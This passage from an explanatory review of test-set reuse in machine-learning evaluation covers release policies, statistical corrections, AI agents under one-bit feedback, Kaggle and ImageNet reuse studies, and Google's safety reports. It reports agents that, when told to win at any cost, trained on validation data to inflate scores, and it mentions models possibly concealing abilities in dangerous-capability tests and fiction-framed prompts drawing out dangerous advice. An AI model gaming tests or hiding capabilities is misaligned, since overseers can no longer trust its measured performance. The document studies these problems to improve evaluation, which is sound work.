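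They measured models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A model with an AUC of 0.8 ranks the patient with the condition higher in 80% of such pairs. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

In the first simulation, each case had 100 measurements, but only six affected the outcome. The developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The test set had 100 cases, and the developer had 50 attempts. At each attempt, the developer gave some weight to an irrelevant measurement, trying a positive weight and then a negative one. After an approval, the developer moved the same weight further in the same direction until a version failed.

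The test owner approved a model if its gain over the original was statistically significant at the 10% level, meaning that a model without the required gain would pass at most 10% of the time. Each approval raised the required gain by 0.01. When the owner applied the 10% level to every attempt without any correction, they approved at least one worse model in 75% of 400 runs. By the last attempt, the test results implied that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

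The 75% does not measure the effect of feedback. The developer sees only fails until the first approval, so a developer under hidden release could submit the same models, with the same chance that at least one worse model passes. First-change release would not lower that chance either, because the policy takes effect only once a model has passed. Feedback causes harm after that, when the developer builds on the model that passed by luck. First-change release would have prevented this harm, but the owner would still have had to correct for 50 attempts.

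### Recycling the error allowance

The plain correction divides the 10% evenly among all the models in the tree of feedback histories. With 50 attempts, the tree holds about 10^15 models, so a model's measured gain must exceed the required gain by more than eight standard errors to pass (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement). Under hidden or first-change release, the owner has to cover only 50 models, and about 2.9 standard errors are enough. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting the same gain under full release takes about eight times as many cases.

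In the simulation, the plain correction kept the rate of wrong approvals at or below 10%. But a threshold of eight standard errors rejects nearly every good model, so Feng and colleagues wanted a correction that approved more of them.

Their main tool is alpha-recycling, an established method for testing several hypotheses. Alpha (α) is the accepted chance of approving at least one unacceptable model, here 10%. It resembles the failure probability δ but covers only wrong approvals. The owner gives each possible test a share of α. When a model passes, the owner can reassign that test's share to later tests.

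When a model passes a test that had a share of one percentage point, the owner can give that share to later tests. If the model is acceptable, the approval was not an error, so the owner has not used up the point. If it is unacceptable, the owner has already made a wrong approval, and further ones don't affect a guarantee that only concerns whether there is at least one. If the model fails, the owner does not get the share back.

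In their simulations, Feng and colleagues passed 80% of the share to the next test. If the next model failed, the test after it received 80% of what was left, and so on. A share of one point therefore added 0.8 points to the next test, 0.16 to the second test if the first model failed, and 0.032 to the third if the first two failed.

A developer who is certain that every model will pass can put the whole 10% on the first test and carry all of it forward after each pass. Every model then faces the same threshold as if it were the only one, until the first fail leaves nothing to carry forward. This is the reverse of first-change release as Renggli and colleagues prove it, where only a pass uses up the test set. It also needs fewer labels than the earlier bounds. In the accuracy-floor example, an owner who cares only about wrong passes and retires the set at the first fail needs 1,843 labels,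 the same number as for a single model, instead of 2,536. The single-model number is enough because a bad model can pass only if the first bad model on the list passes, so the owner has to limit the probability of only that one event.

### Using the similarity between models

The union bound is stricter than necessary when models are similar. Testing two identical models carries no more risk than testing one, because they pass or fail together. Feng and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that estimates how strongly the test results of successive models are related and relaxes the threshold accordingly. It does this within each run of failures that follows an approval, where the owner has seen all the models. It cannot use the similarity of models on other branches of the tree, because the owner never sees them.

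In another procedure, the developer writes down before testing starts exactly how the model would be updated if nobody looked at the results, including the data, the number of training cases and the method of choosing settings. The system builds these hypothetical models and measures them in secret, but never approves them or puts them into service. The more closely a submitted model resembles its planned counterpart, the easier its test. Feng and colleagues expect that for a developer who follows the plan exactly, the correction would grow with the number of tests rather than with the size of the tree.

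This lets a test owner safely benefit from a developer who isn't trying to overfit, which the plain bound does not. If the developer abandons the plan, the guarantee still holds, but the developer will probably get fewer models approved.

### How many good models pass

In a second simulation the developer was trying to improve the model honestly. New cases kept arriving, and the developer retrained on all of them, submitting a new version only if a rough calculation gave it a better than even chance of approval. The test set had 800 cases and could serve for 15 tests. The procedures approved these numbers of models on average:

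| Procedure | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Plain correction for the tree | 2 |
| Recycling | 4.5 |
| Recycling, adjusted for similar models in a run of fails | 5 |
| Recycling, adjusted for a plan written in advance | 5.5 |

Recycling alone brought 2.5 of the 3.5 additional approvals. The other refinements added less and take considerably more work to compute. The last approved model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the planned updates and 0.75 with the plain correction, so strict testing kept better models out of use.

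Feng and colleagues also tried the procedures on records from intensive-care units. The model had to predict, 30 minutes ahead, whether a patient's blood pressure would drop dangerously (a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, averaged over five minutes). It started with data from 40 admissions and learned from one more at a time. All 15 tests used the same 500 admissions. To pass, a new version had to raise AUC and keep its average predicted risk within five percentage points of the actual rate.

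Over 40 repetitions, the procedures ranked in the same order, with the planned updates first. The differences were smaller than in the simulation because the model improved quickly at first and slowly after that. The patients in this experiment were real, but a program still simulated the developer.

The developer learns of each approval under all of these procedures, so they show how to make full release less demanding, but not whether it works better than hiding the results. They help most when passes are common, which is when first-change release does worst. With 5.5 approvals in 15 tests, a first-change test set would last fewer than three tests on average. The thresholds also rely on a bell-curve approximation that may be rough for small test sets, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds at any size.

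### Eight emotion classifiers

Renggli and colleagues tested ease.ml/ci on models that a real team had built. The team had entered eight successive versions of a classifier in Task 3 of SemEval-2019, a language-processing competition. The classifier had to label a user's message as happy, sad, angry or other. The team finished 29th out of 165. After the competition, the organisers published the 5,509 test items.

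The replay ran the versions in their original order and tested whether each new one was better than the old by at least two percentage points, with a reliability of 0.998. Renggli and colleagues set up this test in three ways: hidden release in *fp-free* mode, hidden release in *fn-free* mode, and full release with no false negatives. Seven comparisons at a tolerance of two points would have required 44,268 labels under hidden release by Hoeffding's inequality and up to 58,000 under full release. But no two submissions differed on more than 10% of their predictions, so Bennett's inequality applied, and 5,509 items were enough for a tolerance of 2 points under hidden release and 2.2 under full release.

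The two policies came out so close because there were only seven comparisons, which left 7 models to cover under hidden release and 127 under full release. With 32 comparisons on the same items, the tolerance would be about 2.1 points under hidden release and 3.5 under full release.

The developer preferred the eighth version to the seventh, but results on the hidden items did not support that preference. All three tests kept the seventh.

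The replay provides very little evidence about which policy to choose. The eight models already existed, so nobody could react to a result. Under full release, the developer might have dropped an idea after a fail or learned to exploit the test items, which would have changed the later versions. One team in one competition is also a very small sample. Renggli and colleagues did not replay first-change release, but because the seventh version passed, that policy would have retired the test set no later than that version. The eighth would have needed a new test set with about 5,100 labels.

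### AI agents with one bit or a full score

The developers in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* were AI agents that could react to their results. They were built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus, and each worked alone on one of eight machine-learning tasks. The tasks included predicting incomes from census data, recognising images, judging the sentiment of film reviews and training a small language model. Each agent edited its training program, trained a model, asked for feedback and decided what to try next.

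The agents could not open the examples used for feedback. The paper calls these examples a validation set, but they served the same purpose as the test set in a gated evaluation. The researchers kept a separate holdout set of the same size unused until the run ended. In one condition the agents received each model's exact score, and in the other they learned only whether the model had beaten their best so far, a one-bit version of the Ladder. The researchers ran each condition three times on every task.

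On the holdout sets, one-bit feedback worked as well as scores or slightly better. The paper plots the runs but gives no figures for the differences, and with three runs per condition, a small loss of guidance would be hard to detect. The researchers attribute the success of one-bit feedback to the agents mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. That may not apply to a mature product, where a developer is looking for gains of half a point and would find it useful to know about a near miss.

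For the accuracy guarantee, the researchers limited each run to 50 submissions and seven improvements, which is the same as retiring a test set at the seventh pass. Their proof counts the histories possible under this limit. For 50 models with a tolerance of 4.7 points and 95% reliability, a test owner needs about 1,700 labels under hidden release, 5,000 with retirement at the seventh pass and 8,600 under full release.

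The tolerance is narrower for models that came early in the run. With 5,000 examples, it is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement, which could have come about through 14 million different histories. A sharper calculation for accuracies far from 50% reduced these margins further. On the five classification tasks, the last improvement had these results:

| Task | Examples | Accuracy | Margin of error |
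|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 points |
| Synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| Images in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| Images in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

The gap between the validation and holdout scores was never more than 1.9 points and always lay within the margin. Even the agents that saw exact scores did not overfit noticeably, so the experiment cannot show that one-bit feedback protects a test set better than scores do. It does suggest that a developer loses little guidance when the test owner withholds the score and releases only the outcome.

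No group worked under hidden release. The closest test was a check in which agents received the training data but no feedback or advice. They reached 61.8% on the gene data and 91.1% on the film reviews, about the level of the first model in an ordinary run. But the researchers had told these agents not to tune any settings and to stop once they had a working model. A developer under hidden release could spend weeks comparing versions on a development set, so the check greatly overstates how much hiding the results would hurt performance.

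### Short descriptions as an explanation

The paper's main question is why the agents overfitted so little, and its answer is that the strategies they found were simple enough to describe in a few words. A model tuned to the chance features of 5,000 hidden examples would need a long description, because the description would have to include those features. If a short note is enough to rebuild a model that does equally well, the original model's success cannot depend on much detail from the test set.

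The researchers tested this on the agents that had seen exact scores. Each time one of these agents reached a new best score, a second agent read its notes and summarised the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, which had the training data but not the validation set or the original code, then tried to rebuild the model from the summary. A typical summary named a kind of network and listed settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

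With either length, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's validation score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The three failures were on the two image-recognition tasks. For one language model, even 16 tokens preserved the result, but at eight tokens some important settings dropped out and performance fell sharply.

The formal argument is again a union bound. If a summary has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of size V, there are no more than V^(B+1) possible summaries, and with n validation examples the measured error rate of every model rebuilt from one lies, with probability 1 − δ, within

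√( ((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

of its true value. For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 5,000 examples and 95% reliability, this comes to about 20 percentage points. The formula is far too loose to account for gaps of less than two points. The researchers acknowledge that it is loose, since it treats every string of tokens as equally likely when the agents wrote in a narrow technical shorthand. The bound also applies to the rebuilt model and not to the original. So the case for the explanation rests mainly on the fact that rebuilding worked.

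A list of 50 pass-or-fail results with at most seven passes can carry about 27 bits of information, and a 32-token summary can carry more than 500. One-bit feedback carries far less, which is why it gives a useful guarantee for the agent's own model.

The argument depends on the assumption that the agents knew nothing about the hidden examples beforehand. Most of the datasets are public, and Claude may have seen parts of them in training. The researchers point out that the agents improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model, which makes memorised answers less likely but does not rule them out. In most cases, the validation and holdout sets are two halves of the same public test data. If general knowledge about what works has become tuned to those data, it would raise both the validation and holdout scores and leave no gap between them.

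### When the agents did overfit

The researchers also tried to make the agents overfit. They let the agents open the validation examples, told them to maximise the validation score whatever it took and, for several tasks, made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200. Of 102 models that set a new best, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than their holdout score, because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

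These gains disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the models from summaries of up to 128 tokens. Flagging every model whose rebuilt version fell more than 5% short of the original caught all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. A test owner could check suspicious submissions this way, but each check would require another training run.

The agents overfitted because they had the test data, which none of the three release policies would give them. The researchers did not try the same aggressive instructions with scores alone or with one-bit feedback, so it is unknown how much an agent with those instructions could overfit using only passes and fails. The simulation by Feng and colleagues suggests that a small test set would be at risk.

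### Judging models once, after the search

A developer can get unlimited feedback from one set of data while a second set stays hidden until the end. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, with AI agents that predicted how molecules behave in the body and in other settings. They call it "certify-after-search", in contrast to methods such as the Ladder that restrict feedback during the search.

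The agents saw a validation score after every trial. Separate runs let them change how the program described molecules, rewrite the model code or add outside data. There were 36 prediction tasks in three benchmark groups, with about 100 trials for each kind of change in the largest group and a target of 30 in the others. Afterwards Ning and colleagues froze the version with the best average validation score in each run, retrained it and scored it once on test data whose labels the agents had never read. The average improvements over a strong existing method were, in per cent:

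| Benchmark group | Change | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC (22 tasks) | Description of molecules | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| TDC | Model code | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| TDC | Outside data | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| MoleculeNet (10 tasks) | Description of molecules | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| MoleculeNet | Model code | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| MoleculeNet | Outside data | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Polaris (4 tasks) | Description of molecules | 2.8 | −1.4 |
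| Polaris | Model code | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Polaris | Outside data | 2.2 | −1.9 |

All nine versions had improved on validation, but only four were at least 1% better on the test. The validation sets were small, with about 76 molecules for the smallest TDC task, compared with at least 5,000 examples for the classification tasks in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. That may be one reason these agents' gains carried over to the test so much less well.

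Ning and colleagues suspect that the TDC model code lost its gain on the test because the agents had picked the luckiest of 100 noisy scores. Their figures suggest that this is at most part of the reason. The earliest version they rescored was already 2.1% better on validation but 1.4% worse on the test. By the final version, the validation figure had risen by 2.0 points and the test figure by 1.7, so most of what the agents gained from later feedback carried over to the test. The gap was there almost from the start and may have come from a few lucky early trials or from a difference between the validation and test molecules.

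They give a different explanation for the Polaris data. The agents had added measurements from laboratory tests that didn't match those in the benchmark, which improved performance on validation but worsened it on the test. A larger validation set of the same kind would not have prevented this.

This design combines hidden release for the test set with free use of a development set. The final test judges only a few models, so it needs few labels for a given tolerance. However, the agents ran 100 trials on TDC model code before anyone could know that the result had little value. An occasional hidden check by a third party during the search could have stopped the work earlier, though stopping would itself have revealed a result.

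Gallego (2026) reports similar losses with automated developers in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, where 16 of 53 measured gains did not carry over to held-out settings.

### Hidden from one agent and released to another

The same result can be hidden from one developer and visible to another. The company Weco AI built a system in which research agents work on tasks with public scores but are graded on private scores hidden from them. Another agent sees the grades and rewrites the research agents' code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run in which this second agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

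The research agents worked under hidden release, but the agent that rewrote them received every score. The system kept whichever version had the highest grade so far, so part of the rise could be luck. The company checked for this with four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final version beat the original on all four, so at least some of the improvement was real. On two of the four, however, the version from step 47 did better than the final one from step 85. In two other complete runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites. The company was evaluating its own product, and it had no comparison group in which the rewriting agent saw less.

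### An experiment with all three policies

AI agents would make a direct comparison fairly easy, because researchers can start any number of them from the same state, while a human team can do a project afresh only once. Each agent would get the same training and development data. One group would work under full release, another under hidden release and a third under first-change release. The researchers could then compare the true accuracy of the final models.

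The census task already has enough data for this. Its 50,000 validation examples would allow a tolerance of about 0.9 points under hidden release and 2.0 under full release, at 95% reliability and with 50 submissions. For first-change release, the researchers could divide the examples into ten sets of 5,000, each with a tolerance of about 3.1 points. Ten sets would be enough for agents that improve no more than seven times, but at that tolerance the test could miss many smaller improvements.

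## What years of reuse did to public benchmarks and competitions

When scores are released, 1,000 submissions can, in the worst case, inflate a score on 10,000 yes-or-no questions by roughly 30 points. Researchers have tested models on the best-known public benchmarks far more often than that. Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, and the count leaves out the trials behind each paper. Two studies from 2019 looked for inflated scores and found far less inflation than the worst case allows.

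### New images for two old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took the new images from the same sources as the old ones and, for ImageNet, used only photographs uploaded in a similar period. Two of the researchers labelled the CIFAR-10 images, and paid online workers checked the ImageNet ones. The team then ran classifiers from about a decade of research on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

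Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Such a drop can have three causes, which add up:

old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on the old source) + (accuracy on the old source − accuracy on the new source) + (accuracy on the new source − new score).

The first bracket contains the effect of reuse. The second is the difference between the two collections of images, and the third is chance. At 95% confidence, chance accounts for at most about one point.

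The newest classifiers lost the least accuracy on the new tests. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their developers had the longest history of results to learn from. The classifiers' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test came with 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

These slopes are weaker evidence than they look. Harder images can produce a slope above 1 without any help from reuse. If they doubled every error rate, for instance, each point gained on the old test would be worth two on the new one, and some overfitting could hide in a slope of 1.7. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that allows a closer check. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount and vary as much as the old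 ones, every classifier falls by the same distance on a bell-curve scale, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1). The last column applies this scale to the published accuracies:

| Benchmark | Classifier | Old test | New test | Drop in points | Drop on bell-curve scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
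| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

The distance is nearly constant on CIFAR-10 and slightly larger for the better classifiers on ImageNet. Even if reuse caused all of that increase, it would explain only about 1.5 of the 10.7 points that the best classifier lost.

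Small differences in the choice of images can easily explain the rest. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. The versions differed in how many online workers had recognised the class in each photograph. Average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. On the version with the most recognisable images, it was two points higher than on the original test.

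The study could not rule out that reuse caused the same loss for every classifier. That seems unlikely, since the oldest methods would have to have benefited from reuse as much as the newest. To find out, researchers would need a second test set that was drawn together with the first and then withheld.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions provide such a set. The host usually divides the test examples at random into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which are private. They see their public scores throughout the competition, and the private scores decide the winner at the end. Apart from chance, the gap between a model's two scores therefore measures the effect of feedback.

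Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 used accuracy as the score. In most of the 34, the average gap was within two points of zero and was negative about as often as positive. In the busiest competitions, the gap among the top tenth of submissions was at most about one point. One of these, on speech recognition, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples, and its top submissions tended to score slightly better on the private part.

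This test was less harsh than it would have been if one developer had made all 24,263 submissions. The submissions came from many teams, and a team sees the scores of its own failed attempts but only the best scores of its rivals, so far fewer feedback histories are possible.

Roelofs and colleagues did find traces of overfitting in a finer comparison. They calculated how large a gap a random division of the test examples would produce. In most of the four competitions they examined closely, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. These gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission. Similar models can distort this comparison because the same random division helps or hurts them together. With 200,000 test examples, even a gap too small to matter can be distinguished from chance.

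Five accuracy competitions had larger average gaps. In one, the host had not divided the data randomly. Three had a public or private part of between 90 and 209 examples, and the fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Counting labels can mislead test owners in cases like the fifth, because recordings from one person resemble each other and 4,000 of them carry much less information than 4,000 independent examples.

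The study suggests 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. With that many labels, the union bound guarantees that 32 pass-or-fail results are accurate to within four points with probability 0.9999. The suggestion therefore relies on participants doing much less damage than the bound allows.

Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable at all, which goes further than their data can support. Kaggle limits how often participants may submit, and a team that overfits the public part hurts its own chance of winning. Some of the restraint in these competitions may exist only because the prize depends on a hidden test. In a gated evaluation with full release, the same set is used for both the feedback and the decision, so a developer gains from a lucky pass.

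Later evidence is more limited but points the same way. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, with considerable variation. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a similar check on a benchmark for search engines. The best system on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average on 45 private ones, depending on the measure. With so few private queries, chance could easily explain the difference.

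### Why the damage stayed small

Many models make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and counted two as agreeing on an image if both were right or both wrong. Pairs agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 classifiers were right on 28% of the images and all were wrong on 5%. Images on which every model gets the same result don't affect which model scores highest, which leaves fewer images on which one model could beat the others by luck.

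With 50,000 test images, the ordinary union bound allows 257,397 models with the average accuracy of the 66 models to be tested with an error of at most one point and 95% reliability. Taking the similarity between models into account raises this number about fourfold. The stronger assumption that models err independently outside a shared set of easy images raises it to about 100 million.

In the tree of feedback histories, 257,397 models are enough for only 17 steps, four times that many for 19, and 100 million for 26. If the developer sees exact scores, the third submission alone could be any of 2.5 billion models, more than any of these three figures covers. Models that descend from one another may agree more closely. In an automated search on CIFAR-10, Mania and colleagues found about 97.5% agreement, and this similarity raised the number of testable models at least tenfold. But the test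 owner still cannot check the branches that the developer never took.

Another explanation is that developers do not use their results as an adversary would. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe an analyst by a memory that changes with every result and determines the next question. For one type of analyst, old results fade. If two such analysts remember different things and then receive the same result, the difference between their memories shrinks by a factor λ, which is less than 1. The error after t questions is then at most on the order of

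√(K log t / n), where K = log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ).

K is 1 when λ is 0.5, about 22 when λ is 0.9 and about 460 when λ is 0.99. The number of examples needed for a given error grows in proportion to K, but only logarithmically with the number of questions. Zrnic and Hardt prove a related result for analysts who stick to their first impressions and respond less and less to new results.

Nobody has measured λ for a real development team. A developer who keeps every change that passed may forget all the results, but their effects remain in the current model. This was how the model with a true accuracy of 80% came to score 91 out of 100. Version histories and the notes that AI agents keep would also make λ larger.

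A test is also harder to overfit when each question has more possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with 1,000 classes it rules out only one of them. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proves that with m classes the worst-case excess is at most about the larger of √(k log n/(mn)) and k/n. For 1,000 submissions on 50,000 images with 1,000 classes, this lowers the limit from 14 points to about two, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A test that only asks whether a model's behaviour is acceptable has two classes, so it gets none of this protection.

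Blum and Hardt pointed out that researchers may also follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, because they mostly build on models that set a record and ignore the rest. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour one explanation over another, and several may be true at once.

### Rankings last longer than scores

In his 2025 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* and an essay announcing it, Hardt draws the general lesson from this history that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but accuracies do not. The strongest case is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet in little but size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

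Whether a model passes a gate with a fixed accuracy floor can depend on which test is used. With a floor of 80%, the best ImageNet classifier would have passed on the old test and missed by almost eight points on the new one, though it still beat nearly all the other classifiers. Small leads are less likely to last. Two classifiers 0.4 points apart on the old test both scored 72.2% on the new one.

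Hardt does not expect the same stability from language models. They train on so much web text that nobody knows how much material resembling the test each one has seen. A weaker model may rank higher because it was better prepared, so he proposes training every model on the same task data before comparing them. Benchmarks also often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can then change the order at the top. Keeping the questions secret prevents models from memorising them, but similar questions may still be on the web.

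### When scores did mislead

Individual teams can still fail when the averages are healthy. In a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, one team led the public ranking but finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting settings semi-automatically to raise its score. Its results peaked sharply on the public data but not on the private data. The winner's curve on the public data was much flatter, and a later analysis found that win solid.

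In 2015, the Chinese company Baidu broke the rules of the ImageNet test server, which held the labels of 100,000 images and allowed two submissions a week. The organisers announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in less than six months. Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%. Picking the luckiest of 200 equally good models would lower the measured error by about 0.18 percentage points if their mistakes were independent, and by less if the models were similar. So luck could account for much of Baidu's 0.24-point lead, though that effect would have been small compared with the progress of the preceding years. Baidu apologised, and the organisers asked the team to stay away from the server for a year.

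Chatbot Arena's operators, by contrast, permitted the private testing there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* names Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In one passage, it puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points. That is hard to reconcile with its simulation, in which testing 20 variants gains about 50 points. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second implies about 27.

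The operators replied that any developer may submit more models for testing, and that the simulation treats the best variant's lead as luck when it may reflect real strength. The second objection is partly right, because choosing the better of two models is ordinary development. But the researchers also entered variants of their own in the real Arena and found that multiple entries could bring an advantage even when the models were identical, so that advantage could only have come from luck.

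The operators also said that they publish a score only for the model the developer releases. This removes the luck in the chosen model's score if the score rests only on votes cast after the choice, but not if earlier votes still count. New votes would not correct for tuning a model to what Arena voters like, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on private evaluators, warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular there. A test owner in a gated evaluation can limit the selection problem by counting every private trial against the step budget, whether or not the developer submits that version for approval.

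### From a competition to a gate

Almost all of these records concern the release of scores. Kaggle comes closest to a comparison of policies, because each submission has a released score and a hidden one. But both scores come from a model that the released scores had already shaped. The gap between them measures how much release inflated the score, but nobody knows what the teams would have built without seeing any scores. No competition in the record used first-change release, so its effect on developers is also unknown.

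A gate can also make many wrong decisions even when the average gap is below one point. Suppose a model must get at least 80% of 10,000 examples right, with no allowance for sampling error, and its true accuracy is 79.5%. It passes about 11% of the time. If a developer makes ten equally good versions with independent mistakes, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 70%. The passing version's score would be too high by less than a point on average, which would hardly show on a chart of Kaggle results, but its true accuracy would still be below the required 80%.

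Half a point rarely matters for a photo classifier, but it can matter a great deal when the floor is set by the highest tolerable rate of a dangerous error. The owner of such a test also deals with only one developer, who may behave like the typical Kaggle team or like the one that fell from first place to eighth.

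## What laboratories, benchmark hosts and regulators release

Ease.ml/ci's policies cover only a pass or fail result that one test owner sends to one developer. Large AI companies run many tests on each model and release different amounts of information from each test. Google's red teamers give the model team general findings. ARC Prize, a benchmark host, publishes scores but hides the questions. Few of these practices match full, hidden or first-change release, and the companies often don't make clear how much their own developers learn.

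### General findings from a separate team

In manual red teaming, people try by hand to get a model to break its rules. Google gives this work to specialists outside the team that develops the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has one sentence on feedback: "High-level findings are fed back to the model team." Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) repeats the sentence and places the specialists in Google's Trust & Safety organisation.

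Neither card defines a high-level finding or states whether the model team can see the prompts. For Gemini 2.5, in 2025, Google withheld the prompts from the model team to prevent overfitting. Google may still withhold them and not mention it in a short model card, but outsiders cannot tell from these two cards.

Suppose testers find that a model gives dangerous advice when the request is part of a story. A developer who learns only this can train the model on many kinds of fictional requests, and the testers can still use the hidden prompts to check whether the training worked. If the developer also has the prompts, the testers have to write new ones.

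A written finding can also carry far more information than a pass or fail. In the accuracy-floor example (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.0001), suppose the developer receives a 32-token summary and then submits one more model to be tested on the same examples. A union bound over every possible summary would require about 75,000 labels for that model. This is much too cautious, because most 32-token strings are not findings, but it shows that counting possible messages gives no useful guarantee when the feedback is in prose. Testers who write new prompts for each model don't need such a guarantee.

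The public sees a different selection of results. In the July model card, Google reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash broke its text safety policies 1.35 percentage points less often than Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 5.45 points less often across multiple languages. It doesn't give the number of prompts or a margin of error. If the two models got different verdicts on a tenth of the prompts, the test would need at least about 2,200 prompts for a 1.35-point fall to exceed two standard errors. Google expects some variation in these automated results and has people check the flagged answers.

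Google also revises the prompts over time and warns that results in different model cards are not directly comparable. It makes these revisions to improve the tests, not in response to any particular result, but they also limit the damage from reusing prompts. Two models can still be compared fairly on the same new prompts, even if those prompts are harder than the old ones.

For child safety, both cards report that the model met the launch thresholds that expert teams had set. Neither card gives the thresholds or the number of earlier versions that missed them. A pass at the first attempt is stronger evidence than a pass after ten related failures, but readers can't tell from the cards which of these happened.

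### Tests in which a high score is bad news

Google also checks whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", at which it could create a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. A score that is too low on such a test is more dangerous than a lucky high score, which makes the company more careful than necessary. The score could be too low because the testers didn't bring out everything the model can do, or because the model concealed an ability. A developer who wants to release the model benefits from a low score, so the guarantee has to limit the chance of underestimating what the model can do.

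Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that if the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model had. Ease.ml/ci's *fp-free* mode similarly counts an unclear result as a fail. Google also sets alert thresholds to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment.

Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but decided after further analysis that it had not. A second look can correct a mistake, but it can also introduce bias. If a test owner re-examines only the results that would restrict a release, the extra analysis can only remove warnings, which raises the chance of missing a real danger.

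Google published the number of challenges solved in its cyberattack test. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version and none of 13 in the second. The model met the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google has retired its other cybersecurity evaluations because they added little to this one. A test owner may need to replace a test that no longer distinguishes between models, even if no developer has overfitted to it.

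The tested model was not always the released one. Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. After general capability tests showed no material change, it did limited additional testing on the final version. Outside groups also tested an earlier version. A statistical guarantee covers only the tested model, so applying the results to the final version depends on how similar the two were. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google relied mainly on results from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it considered more capable, and did additional cyber testing.

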